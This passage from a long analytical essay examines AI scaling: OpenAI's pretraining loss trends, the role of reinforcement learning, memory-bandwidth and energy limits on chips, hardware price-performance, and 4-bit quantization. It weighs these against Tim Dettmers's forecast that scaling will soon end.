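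The smallest improvements in loss may therefore be the most valuable. Pachocki expects that near the floor, loss will fall more slowly but each small gain will bring a larger leap in intelligence. This is somewhat plausible, because 0.01 nats is a larger share of the avoidable error when little of that error remains. But OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is, so nobody can yet check whether the leaps get larger as models approach it. Pachocki also noticed the match between loss and ability only afterward, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new ones at around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say what they will be. Other parts of training improved during the same years, so the lower loss may not explain all of the progress in mathematics.

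### Better models with the same loss

Ability does not depend on loss alone. The losses of OpenAI's models were nearly flat from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but the length of the programming tasks they could complete grew 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of this length, measured in human working time: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

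Much of this came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, and developers adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is how models such as o1 learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Jared Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

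Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
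| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002 nats. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

GPT-4.5 is the exception in the table, because OpenAI improved it mainly by making it larger. When it came out in February 2025, it disappointed many people who had hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had lowered the loss by about 0.08 nats, and GPT-4.5 lowered it by only another 0.034, which helps explain the disappointment. The smaller drop looks like diminishing returns, but outsiders can't say how steeply the returns diminished without knowing how much compute each model used.

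The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence about ability. The model scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which is a substantial gain. It looked weak next to o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which had gained more than 15 points with no improvement in pretraining. In early 2025 reinforcement learning was the better investment. But the larger model was not necessarily a waste, because according to Pachocki, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. GPT-4.5's score does not show how good a reasoning model OpenAI could have made from it.

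Progress across the field seems to have sped up when developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. But in a related analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, possibly because developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work.

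Whether such a speedup can happen again matters for the long run. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at the two leading companies separately and finds that each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. This suggests that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. If so, the switch to reinforcement learning was a one-off for each company, but an unusually valuable one, because it seems to have raised their rate of improvement rather than just giving them a single gain.

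### The sudden fall of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and by 0.156 nats a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

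Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each equal multiple of compute removes the same fraction of a shrinking reducible loss. With the Chinchilla exponents, quadrupling compute every year would remove 22% of the remaining reducible loss each year. If 0.30 nats were left, the loss would fall by 0.066 in the first year, 0.051 in the second and 0.040 in the third. Even a constant yearly drop would be better than this prediction, so a drop that grows each year needs explaining.

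Part of the explanation may be that the years before 2026 were unusually bad. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 nats a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, the recent fall is mostly delayed catch-up and should slow down when the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

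A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with a vocabulary of about twice as many tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions for the same text, but each prediction is harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 with the old one. The flat years would then have been less flat, and the acceleration in 2026 smaller. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, as long as OpenAI kept the same tokenizer from GPT-4o onward.

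The test set is also small, and thirteen is a small number of models for estimating two slopes and a bend. The test set consists entirely of code, so if OpenAI trained its recent models on a larger share of code, they would predict this sample better without improving as much on other text. Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact is therefore reasonable, at least for the exact factor of seven.

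An artifact is a less convincing explanation for the whole fall, because a Microsoft model has also gone well below the old plateau on the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Microsoft used the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. Microsoft is a longtime partner of OpenAI, though, so this is not a fully independent check.

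Even if every measurement is right, it is hard to say how much progress the fall represents, because the floor is unknown. Suppose again that the Chinchilla exponents apply. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, which a large company might achieve mostly by building more data centers. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall is equivalent to a 100-fold increase, much of which would probably have to come from better methods.

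### Dettmers's forecast after one year

Dettmers's forecast of one or perhaps two more years of scaling could still prove right, because it allowed for gains in 2026 and runs to the end of 2027. But it fits the first year badly. If developers were close to the last increase in scale they could afford, their improvements should be shrinking. Instead, the prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell further in 2026 than in the previous three years together. In February, METR also estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Lee warns against relying on that number, since METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so few remained that could show its limit.

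Dettmers could reply that a burst of delayed progress is compatible with an approaching limit, which is a fair answer if gw is right about the backlog. But from 2023 to 2025, before that burst, OpenAI's pretraining went through something like the stall he predicts for the whole field, and its models still became far more capable. To show that progress will end, he would therefore have to show that gains from reinforcement learning are running out too. His argument about cost may well apply there, because reasoning models generate many more tokens for each answer, which makes each answer more expensive.

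His broader doubt that AI will soon do whatever people can do has stronger support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. Benchmarks favor tasks with a clear result that a program can check, whereas real work is messier. For OpenAI's own work, the essay uses a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It finds that this length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Under the formula from Sinha and colleagues, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the task length by about two thirds at any level of accuracy but does not change its growth rate, so the stricter standard alone cannot explain the slower growth.

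## What it costs a chip to move data, and whether chips still improve

Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. If the price of compute halved every two years, a developer could afford that increase on today's budget after about eleven years. But Dettmers thinks the price has essentially stopped falling, because memory can't supply data fast enough to support more arithmetic and manufacturers have run out of ways to compensate.

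### The energy in a multiplication and in its inputs

A chip has several levels of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), registers beside the arithmetic units hold hundreds of kilobytes, and slower memory outside the processor holds dozens of gigabytes, with caches in between. A program has to copy data inward through these levels before the arithmetic units can use it.

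Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), gave figures for the differences in his talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a sum | 1.5 |
| Fetching a word from a memory of a few kilobytes nearby | 5 |
| Fetching a word from a memory of megabytes on the same chip | 50 |
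| Fetching a word from gigabytes of off-chip memory | 640 |

A word is typically 32 bits, enough for both inputs of a 16-bit multiplication, so fetching the inputs from off-chip memory takes about 430 times as much energy as multiplying them. The gap is probably wider now, because the multiplication figure comes from an old manufacturing process and arithmetic has become more energy-efficient since. But the stacked memory in AI chips takes less energy to read than the kind in the table. Dally puts it at 5 picojoules per bit, or 160 per word, though carrying the bits 48 millimeters across a large processor and back takes almost as much energy again.

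Dettmers is right that moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. How much this matters depends on how many times a program uses the data it has fetched. If it does 430 multiplications with the same word of data, the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch.

### The roofline

Speed works the same way. Each second, memory can deliver a fixed number of bytes, called its bandwidth. A program therefore can't do more operations per second than this bandwidth times its arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte. Nor can it exceed the chip's rated speed. Hence

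attainable speed = the lesser of (rated arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline because a graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat. The roofline assumes the chip fetches its next data while working on the current data.

Nvidia rates the H100, its main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. That is about 590 operations for each byte moved, so a program that does fewer has to wait for memory.

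Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, for a single user. For every token it generates, the chip reads 70 gigabytes from memory and does 140 billion operations, or 2 per byte. The reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. The user gets about 48 tokens a second, and the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

Larger batches raise the number of operations per byte. If we ignore the key-value cache for the moment, the roofline gives:

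| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Share of arithmetic used | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3% | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 64 | 11% | 1,500 | 48 |
| 295 | 590 | 100% | 14,100 | 48 |
| 590 | 1,180 | 100% | 14,100 | 24 |

Each additional user adds almost no time until there are about 295. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the speed, and adding users slows everyone down.

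Sharing the parameters among users helps less once the cache is counted, because each user needs a separate record of their own conversation. At 512 kilobytes per token, as in the 64-layer example from How To Scale Your Model, a conversation of 8,000 tokens has a cache of about 4.1 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for only two such users after the parameters are loaded. More chips would provide more memory, but they would still have to read every user's cache for every new token. With very many users, reading the parameters adds little to the total, and the intensity approaches 140 billion operations divided by 4.1 billion bytes, or 34 operations per byte. That is 6% of what an H100 needs, not counting the arithmetic in attention itself, so a smaller cache would help more than faster arithmetic.

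When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens already gives 2,000 operations per byte. Training also handles many tokens at once. Memory bandwidth is therefore mainly a problem for generating text, which is most of what a reasoning model does.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect by comparing two older models of nearly the same size. BERT-Base processes all its tokens together, while GPT-2 generates them one at a time. On an Intel processor with one user, GPT-2 took far longer to perform about the same number of operations.

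The imbalance arose over 20 years, as the rated arithmetic speed of server chips grew about 60,000-fold while memory bandwidth grew about 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips about 30-fold. Part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using lower-precision numbers, which also take up fewer bytes, so the effective gap grew by less than these figures suggest.

### Whether the cost grows with the square of distance

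The energy a chip uses to move a bit is proportional to the distance the bit travels. The chip sends the bit by charging or discharging a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's capacitance, and the capacitance is proportional to the wire's length. Dally therefore uses a constant rate of about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimeter. Dettmers writes in his essay that the cost of movement grows with the square of distance, which is wrong for energy.

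The delay of a bare wire grows with the square of its length, because delay depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, and both increase with length. Chip designers avoid this by placing repeaters, which are small amplifiers, at regular intervals along the wire. Each segment then has the same short delay, so the total delay grows in proportion to distance. Delay over optical fiber is also proportional to distance.

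A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* points out that the amount of arithmetic a flat chip can do grows with its area, while its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge. Doubling a chip's length and width makes room for four times the arithmetic but only twice the bandwidth.

Even this doesn't affect every program. The wider chip also has room for four times as much on-chip memory, so it can hold blocks of a large matrix that are twice as wide and do twice as many operations with each byte it fetches. Combined with twice the bandwidth, that is enough to supply four times the arithmetic. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of training, can therefore keep a bigger chip busy. Generating text for a few users can't, because each parameter is used in too few operations, however much memory the chip has.

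Dettmers's argument doesn't require the resources used to move data to grow with the square of the distance. Linear growth is enough to make moving data take more resources than arithmetic, though it makes his limit less abrupt than quadratic growth would.

### How far away the physical limits are

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS chips in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the type of circuit used in practically all processors. They added up the least energy a chip could use to switch transistors and charge wires, and the least it could lose to current leaking through transistors that are off. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

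A factor of 200 leaves quite a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured that rate at a fixed 16 bits. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but also says efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year, and a 200-fold gain would then take about 21 years. It also reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, a gain of roughly 32% a year.

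Dally concluded in 2023 that chips could still improve by several orders of magnitude, but that each was getting harder to achieve. For example, lowering the voltage saves energy because energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage, but chips already run at about half a volt, and transistors become too slow much below that.

A large training run could reach a limit sooner than any single chip. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph studied this in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). To do more arithmetic in the same three months, a developer has to divide the work among more chips. Each chip then does a smaller part of each multiplication, but the data it must exchange with the others shrinks more slowly than its arithmetic, so at some point the links between chips limit the speed of training.

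Each step of training also takes at least as long as the chips need to exchange signals, however many chips there are. These steps have to run in order, because the program must finish adjusting the parameters on one batch of text before it starts the next, and within each batch it must go through the layers one after another.

Under their baseline assumptions, utilization begins to fall noticeably in training runs above about 10^28 operations, and a run above about 10^31 is infeasible even at low utilization. The second halving of Chinchilla's reducible loss would take 1.4 × 10^27 operations, well below the point where utilization begins to fall, but the third would take 6.8 × 10^28, which is above it.

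In 2024 they expected developers to reach 10^28 within about three years if growth continued at its recent rate, which is close to the end date in Dettmers's forecast. Growth has been slower, though, and Josh You did not expect even a run of 10^27 before 2027. The limits also depend on how the developer trains the model. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, and a model with fewer, wider layers does less of its computation in sequence. If either change works without harming the model, much larger runs become possible.

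### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Dettmers's claim is about performance per cost, so the relevant figure is how much arithmetic a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this figure in November 2026.

This measure largely excludes the benefit of lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves the result unchanged.

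Nvidia's A100 from 2020 has about 0.64 times the H100's performance per dollar, the GB200 from 2024 has 1.76 times, and the GB300 from 2025 has 2.33 times. From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar grew 3.6-fold in five years, or about 29% a year. All these chips have Tensor Cores, so the increase doesn't come from introducing them. An older Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about 32% a year. There is no clear sign of a 2018 peak in these numbers.

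The last step, from the GB200 to the GB300, looks more like what Dettmers describes. By Nvidia's specifications, the two chips are equally fast at 8 bits. The GB300 is faster only at 4 bits, where it does three times as many operations as at 8 bits rather than the usual two, and Epoch AI's adjustment doesn't remove that extra factor. At 8 bits the GB300 would score about 1.55, so it is worse value than the GB200 for anyone who can't use 4-bit arithmetic. A dollar buys 4.7 times as many 4-bit operations on a GB300 as 8-bit operations on an H100.

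Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also found steady growth at fixed precision, with the 16-bit speed of AI chips increasing by 36% a year. This figure is per chip, and newer chips cost more.

The 49% average is harder to interpret than the comparison between individual chips because progress was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Someone who saw only the first half of the period might well have agreed with Dettmers.

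Chip prices also depend on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, partly because Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, compute would become cheaper without any technical progress. That gain could be large, but it would happen only once.

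### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

The best evidence for Dettmers's argument comes from Nvidia. At the 2023 Hot Chips conference, Dally showed that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models had increased about a thousandfold in ten years, and he divided the gain into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 |
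| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometers | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. The size and energy use of a multiplication circuit grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so using a quarter of the bits can make arithmetic up to 16 times as fast. Nvidia has since added 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI concludes in its 2026 overview that there is little or no room to go lower.

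The second factor came from doing more work with each instruction. Fetching and decoding one instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, an overhead 20 times the 1.5 picojoules that Dally gives for a single multiplication and addition. With Tensor Core instructions, the overhead is only 16% to 22%. Removing the rest would make the chip at most about 1.2 times as efficient, so the 12.5-fold gain can't be repeated.

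Sparsity is useful only if a developer sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. The remaining factor of 2.5 came from better manufacturing, an improvement of less than 10% a year. It is the only one of the four factors that manufacturers could plausibly repeat at the same size in the next decade.

Dettmers is mostly right about the history. Most of the thousandfold gain came from design features that a manufacturer can add only once, and the underlying transistors contributed little. But he is wrong to conclude that improvement had stopped. Performance per dollar still grew by about 29% a year after the A100, which already had matrix instructions, and that figure mostly excludes gains from shorter number formats. The thousandfold gain in a decade was much faster, equivalent to doubling every year.

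### The accelerators of 2026

Nvidia's newest chip generation is Vera Rubin, and its main rival is AMD's MI455X. The table uses the manufacturers' ratings. The users column repeats the earlier calculation for a dense model, without the cache. At 4 bits per parameter, a byte holds two parameters, so serving one user takes 4 operations per byte.

| Chip | Rated arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Users needed to keep the arithmetic busy | Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | Chips linked at that speed |
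|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 3.35 | 295 | 0.9 | 8 |
| GB300 (2025) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 8 | 470 | 1.8 | 72 |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | 50,000 at 4 bits | 22 | 570 | 3.6 | 72 |
| MI455X (2026) | 40,000 at 4 bits | 23.3 | 430 | 3.6 | 72 |

Memory bandwidth grew more than sixfold from the H100 to Vera Rubin, or about 60% a year, much faster than the long-run trend that Gholami and colleagues found. Arithmetic speed grew even faster. Vera Rubin therefore needs about twice as many users as the H100 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, and a larger share of those units will sit idle when there are few users.

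AMD says its MI455X chip ran the model DeepSeek-R1 up to 30% faster than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. AMD measured its chip in its own laboratory, in a test where all requests are available at once and nobody is waiting for a reply.

The last two columns may matter more than the arithmetic. An H100 server lets eight chips exchange data at full speed, but data leaving the server has to use a slower network. A GB300 rack links 72 chips at twice that speed, which particularly helps a mixture of experts. If each token goes through one expert in 32, each expert processes only a thirty-second of the batch, so a GB300 would need about 15,000 users instead of 470 to reuse each parameter equally often. A rack can hold that many users' caches more easily than a server can, and can quickly send their tokens to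 whichever chip stores the right expert.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, taking into account memory and links as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for their 8-bit arithmetic.

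*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with larger and faster memory. The GB300's bandwidth is only 1.7 times the H200's, so most of the gain has to come from greater memory capacity, 4-bit arithmetic and faster links. But when Epoch AI checked its model against a GB300 running Kimi K3, a large Chinese AI model, the chip's actual throughput was only about half the prediction.

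Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, to bring an improvement of only about 2.2 times. Dettmers would predict roughly this, since going from 8 linked chips to 72 was a large gain and Vera Rubin racks still link 72. Even so, a 2.2-fold improvement in one generation would mean that chips are still far from the point where they stop improving.

Nvidia's own numbers are far higher. It reports that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, and that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack when each user gets 160 tokens a second.

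The second figure depends heavily on that speed. At 160 tokens a second, a chip has about 6 milliseconds per token, and a GB300 can read at most 50 gigabytes from its memory in that time. As a system approaches its maximum speed, it has to use smaller batches, and its throughput falls toward that of the single-user case. A new system that can still use large batches at the same speed will look far better. At slower speeds, where both systems can use large batches, the ratio should be much smaller.

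### Stacked memory, packaging and optical links

Manufacturers can still add bandwidth. Dally simulated a language model with 20 billion parameters running on an H100-class chip with ten times the actual memory bandwidth. The simulated chip generated text 3.6 times as fast with large batches, and 8.9 times as fast when each token had to appear within 20 milliseconds.

The most direct way to reduce the energy used to move data is to put memory on top of the processor instead of beside it. By Dally's figures, fetching a bit from today's stacked memory takes about 10 picojoules, 6.4 of which are used to move it sideways across the memory chip and the processor. Placing memory on top of the processor could remove much of that sideways travel, and connections could cover the chip's whole surface instead of only its edge. However, processors run hot and memory works badly when hot, so cooling such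 a stack is difficult.

Better packaging, which places several chips close together on a shared base, has let Nvidia build each Blackwell processor from two large pieces of silicon and surround it with more memory. Each package can do more, but the buyer still pays for every piece in it. Better packaging saves money mainly by replacing slow links with fast ones.

Memory is also scarce, and its price jumped in early 2026. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production, according to Epoch AI's overview. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing 4.1-fold a year, but that AI chips used over 90% of all high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025. Because AI companies can't take a much larger share, further growth depends on new factories and denser memory.

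Optical links would help most between racks. Copper cables carry the fastest signals only a few meters, while light travels much farther with little loss. Most of the energy in an optical link goes into converting the signal at each end, so a longer link uses almost no extra energy. With cheap enough converters, a manufacturer could link hundreds or thousands of chips at the speed now available within a rack.

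Data sent as light still takes time to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, which covers joining data centers in different regions. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber. More bandwidth would therefore raise the lower of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's two limits, which comes from how much data the links can carry, but would do little about the higher one, which comes from waiting for signals.

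### What better chips have paid for

Dettmers's inference also relies on the claim that GPUs previously improved fast enough to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* contradicts this. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and their training cost about 3.5-fold. Cheaper compute accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Developers were therefore paying exponentially rising costs throughout the years when scaling worked best.

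Chip improvements alone are too slow to sustain rapid scaling. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a developer with a constant budget has to wait about 10 years for the 49-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss. At 29% a year, the wait is 15 years. If chips stopped improving, increasing compute fivefold a year would require spending to grow fivefold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That would bring the end of scaling closer, but 3.5-fold growth in spending can't continue for long either.

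## Storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits

Most of the growth rates above leave out the savings from storing numbers in fewer bits, although these savings contributed the most to Nvidia's thousandfold speedup. Many developers are now moving from 8 bits to 4, and each such reduction makes the numbers less accurate.

### How quantization works

Engineers call storing numbers in fewer bits quantization. Four bits can form only 16 patterns. The 4-bit floating-point format in current AI chips uses them for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A model's weights don't naturally fall on these levels, so a program splits them into small blocks and stores one extra number, the scale, with each block. It then works through each block as follows:

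1. Find the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and divide it by 6. The result is the scale.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which turns the largest into 6 or −6.
3. Round each result to the nearest available level and store it.
4. To use a weight again, multiply the stored level by the scale.

Take a block of eight weights. The largest is 0.60, so the scale is 0.1.

| | | | | | | | | |
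|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.31 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.1 | −6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −4.3 | 0.9 |
| Rounded | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | −6 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Restored | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Restored if the fourth weight were −6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −6.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Each restored weight is within 0.03 of the original. The last row has an outlier, a number far larger than its neighbors, which raises the scale to 1 and causes five of the other seven weights to become zero. Outliers cause most of the damage in quantization. They occur in the weights and also in the activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer). Smaller blocks help because each outlier affects fewer neighbors, but they need more scales.

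### Three formats and their real size

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the main formats. MXFP4 is an open industry standard and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own. The FP8 row uses the block size from Nvidia's 8-bit comparison model.

| Format | Weights per scale | Bits per scale | Bits per weight, including the scale | Speed compared with 16-bit (GB200) | Speed compared with 16-bit (GB300) |
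|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 16,384 | 32 | 8.0 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 | 4.25 | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 | 4.5 | 4× | 6× |

8-bit numbers have enough levels and range for a large block of them to share one scale. At 4 bits, the scale matters much more. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, the smallest power of two that avoids cutting off the largest weight is 0.125. Dividing −0.60 by it gives −4.8, which rounds to −4 and comes back as −0.50. NVFP4 stores its scales as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can come within about 6% of the ideal value, and adds one 32-bit scale for each whole table of weights. It uses a quarter of a bit more per weight than MXFP4.

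A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 39 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter, instead of 140 at 16 bits. An H100 can read it from memory in 12 milliseconds instead of 42, so a single user could get up to 85 tokens a second instead of 24. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert the weights to a longer format before multiplying them. Training can also benefit from 4-bit storage without 4-bit arithmetic. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored activations and sent data between chips in 4 bits, but did the main multiplications in 8.

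Shorter numbers also need much smaller multiplication circuits, because a circuit has to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other. The chip as a whole gains less, partly because it still adds up the products in 32 bits. The arithmetic gets faster only if a program shortens both numbers in each multiplication, the weight and the activation. Shortening only the weights still saves memory and bandwidth.

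### Why 4 bits looked best

Storing each weight in fewer bits leaves room in memory for more weights. Thirty gigabytes can hold a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each or one with 60 billion at 4 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, asked which is more accurate. They took trained models from several families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, and rounded their weights to between 3 and 8 bits. In more than 35,000 experiments, they compared models of equal total size in bits on four tests of language and common sense.

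For a given total size, accuracy rose steadily as weight precision dropped from 16 bits to 4, then fell at 3. The curves for different precisions were nearly parallel, so the best choice barely depended on model size. Four bits worked best because models lost almost no accuracy at 6 or 8 bits, so the memory used for those extra bits would have been better used for more parameters. Rounding to 3 bits clearly hurt accuracy, and the largest models of two families fell almost to the level of random guessing. Keeping 16-bit precision for the 2% of weight dimensions most affected by outliers made these models stable again, but they still did worse than 4-bit models of the same total size.

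Block size mattered nearly as much as the number of bits. Shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 added only 0.24 bits per weight, and for one family of models it improved accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer didn't regard 4 bits as a fixed limit, because their methods rounded each weight without using data to choose the best rounding. In a small comparison, GPTQ, a method that does use data, did better at 2 bits than plain rounding did at 3. They also warned that their results apply to small batches, where reading the weights is the main delay.

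### Low precision as a loss of parameters

Two years later, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to the scaling law itself. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that a model with shorter weights behaves like a smaller model. The parameter count N in the usual formula becomes an effective count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

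P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. With many bits, the bracket is close to 1 and every parameter counts almost fully, but each counts for only a fraction when there are few bits. Using fewer bits for the activations and the key-value cache as well multiplies the effective parameter count by two more brackets of the same kind.

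Kumar and colleagues then assumed that training compute is proportional to the number of bits and calculated that the best precision for training is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. They warned that models trained below 4 bits would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

They also found that quantizing a model after training does more damage the more text the model was trained on. The damage grows roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter, and beyond a certain point, more training makes the quantized model worse. They suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

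This could be a problem for companies that overtrain small models to make them cheaper to serve. The model in the earlier example, a quarter of Chinchilla's size, would be trained on over 1,600 tokens per parameter. If Kumar's result holds for large models, rounding harms such a model most, so the savings from overtraining and from quantization partly cancel.

### What later experiments changed

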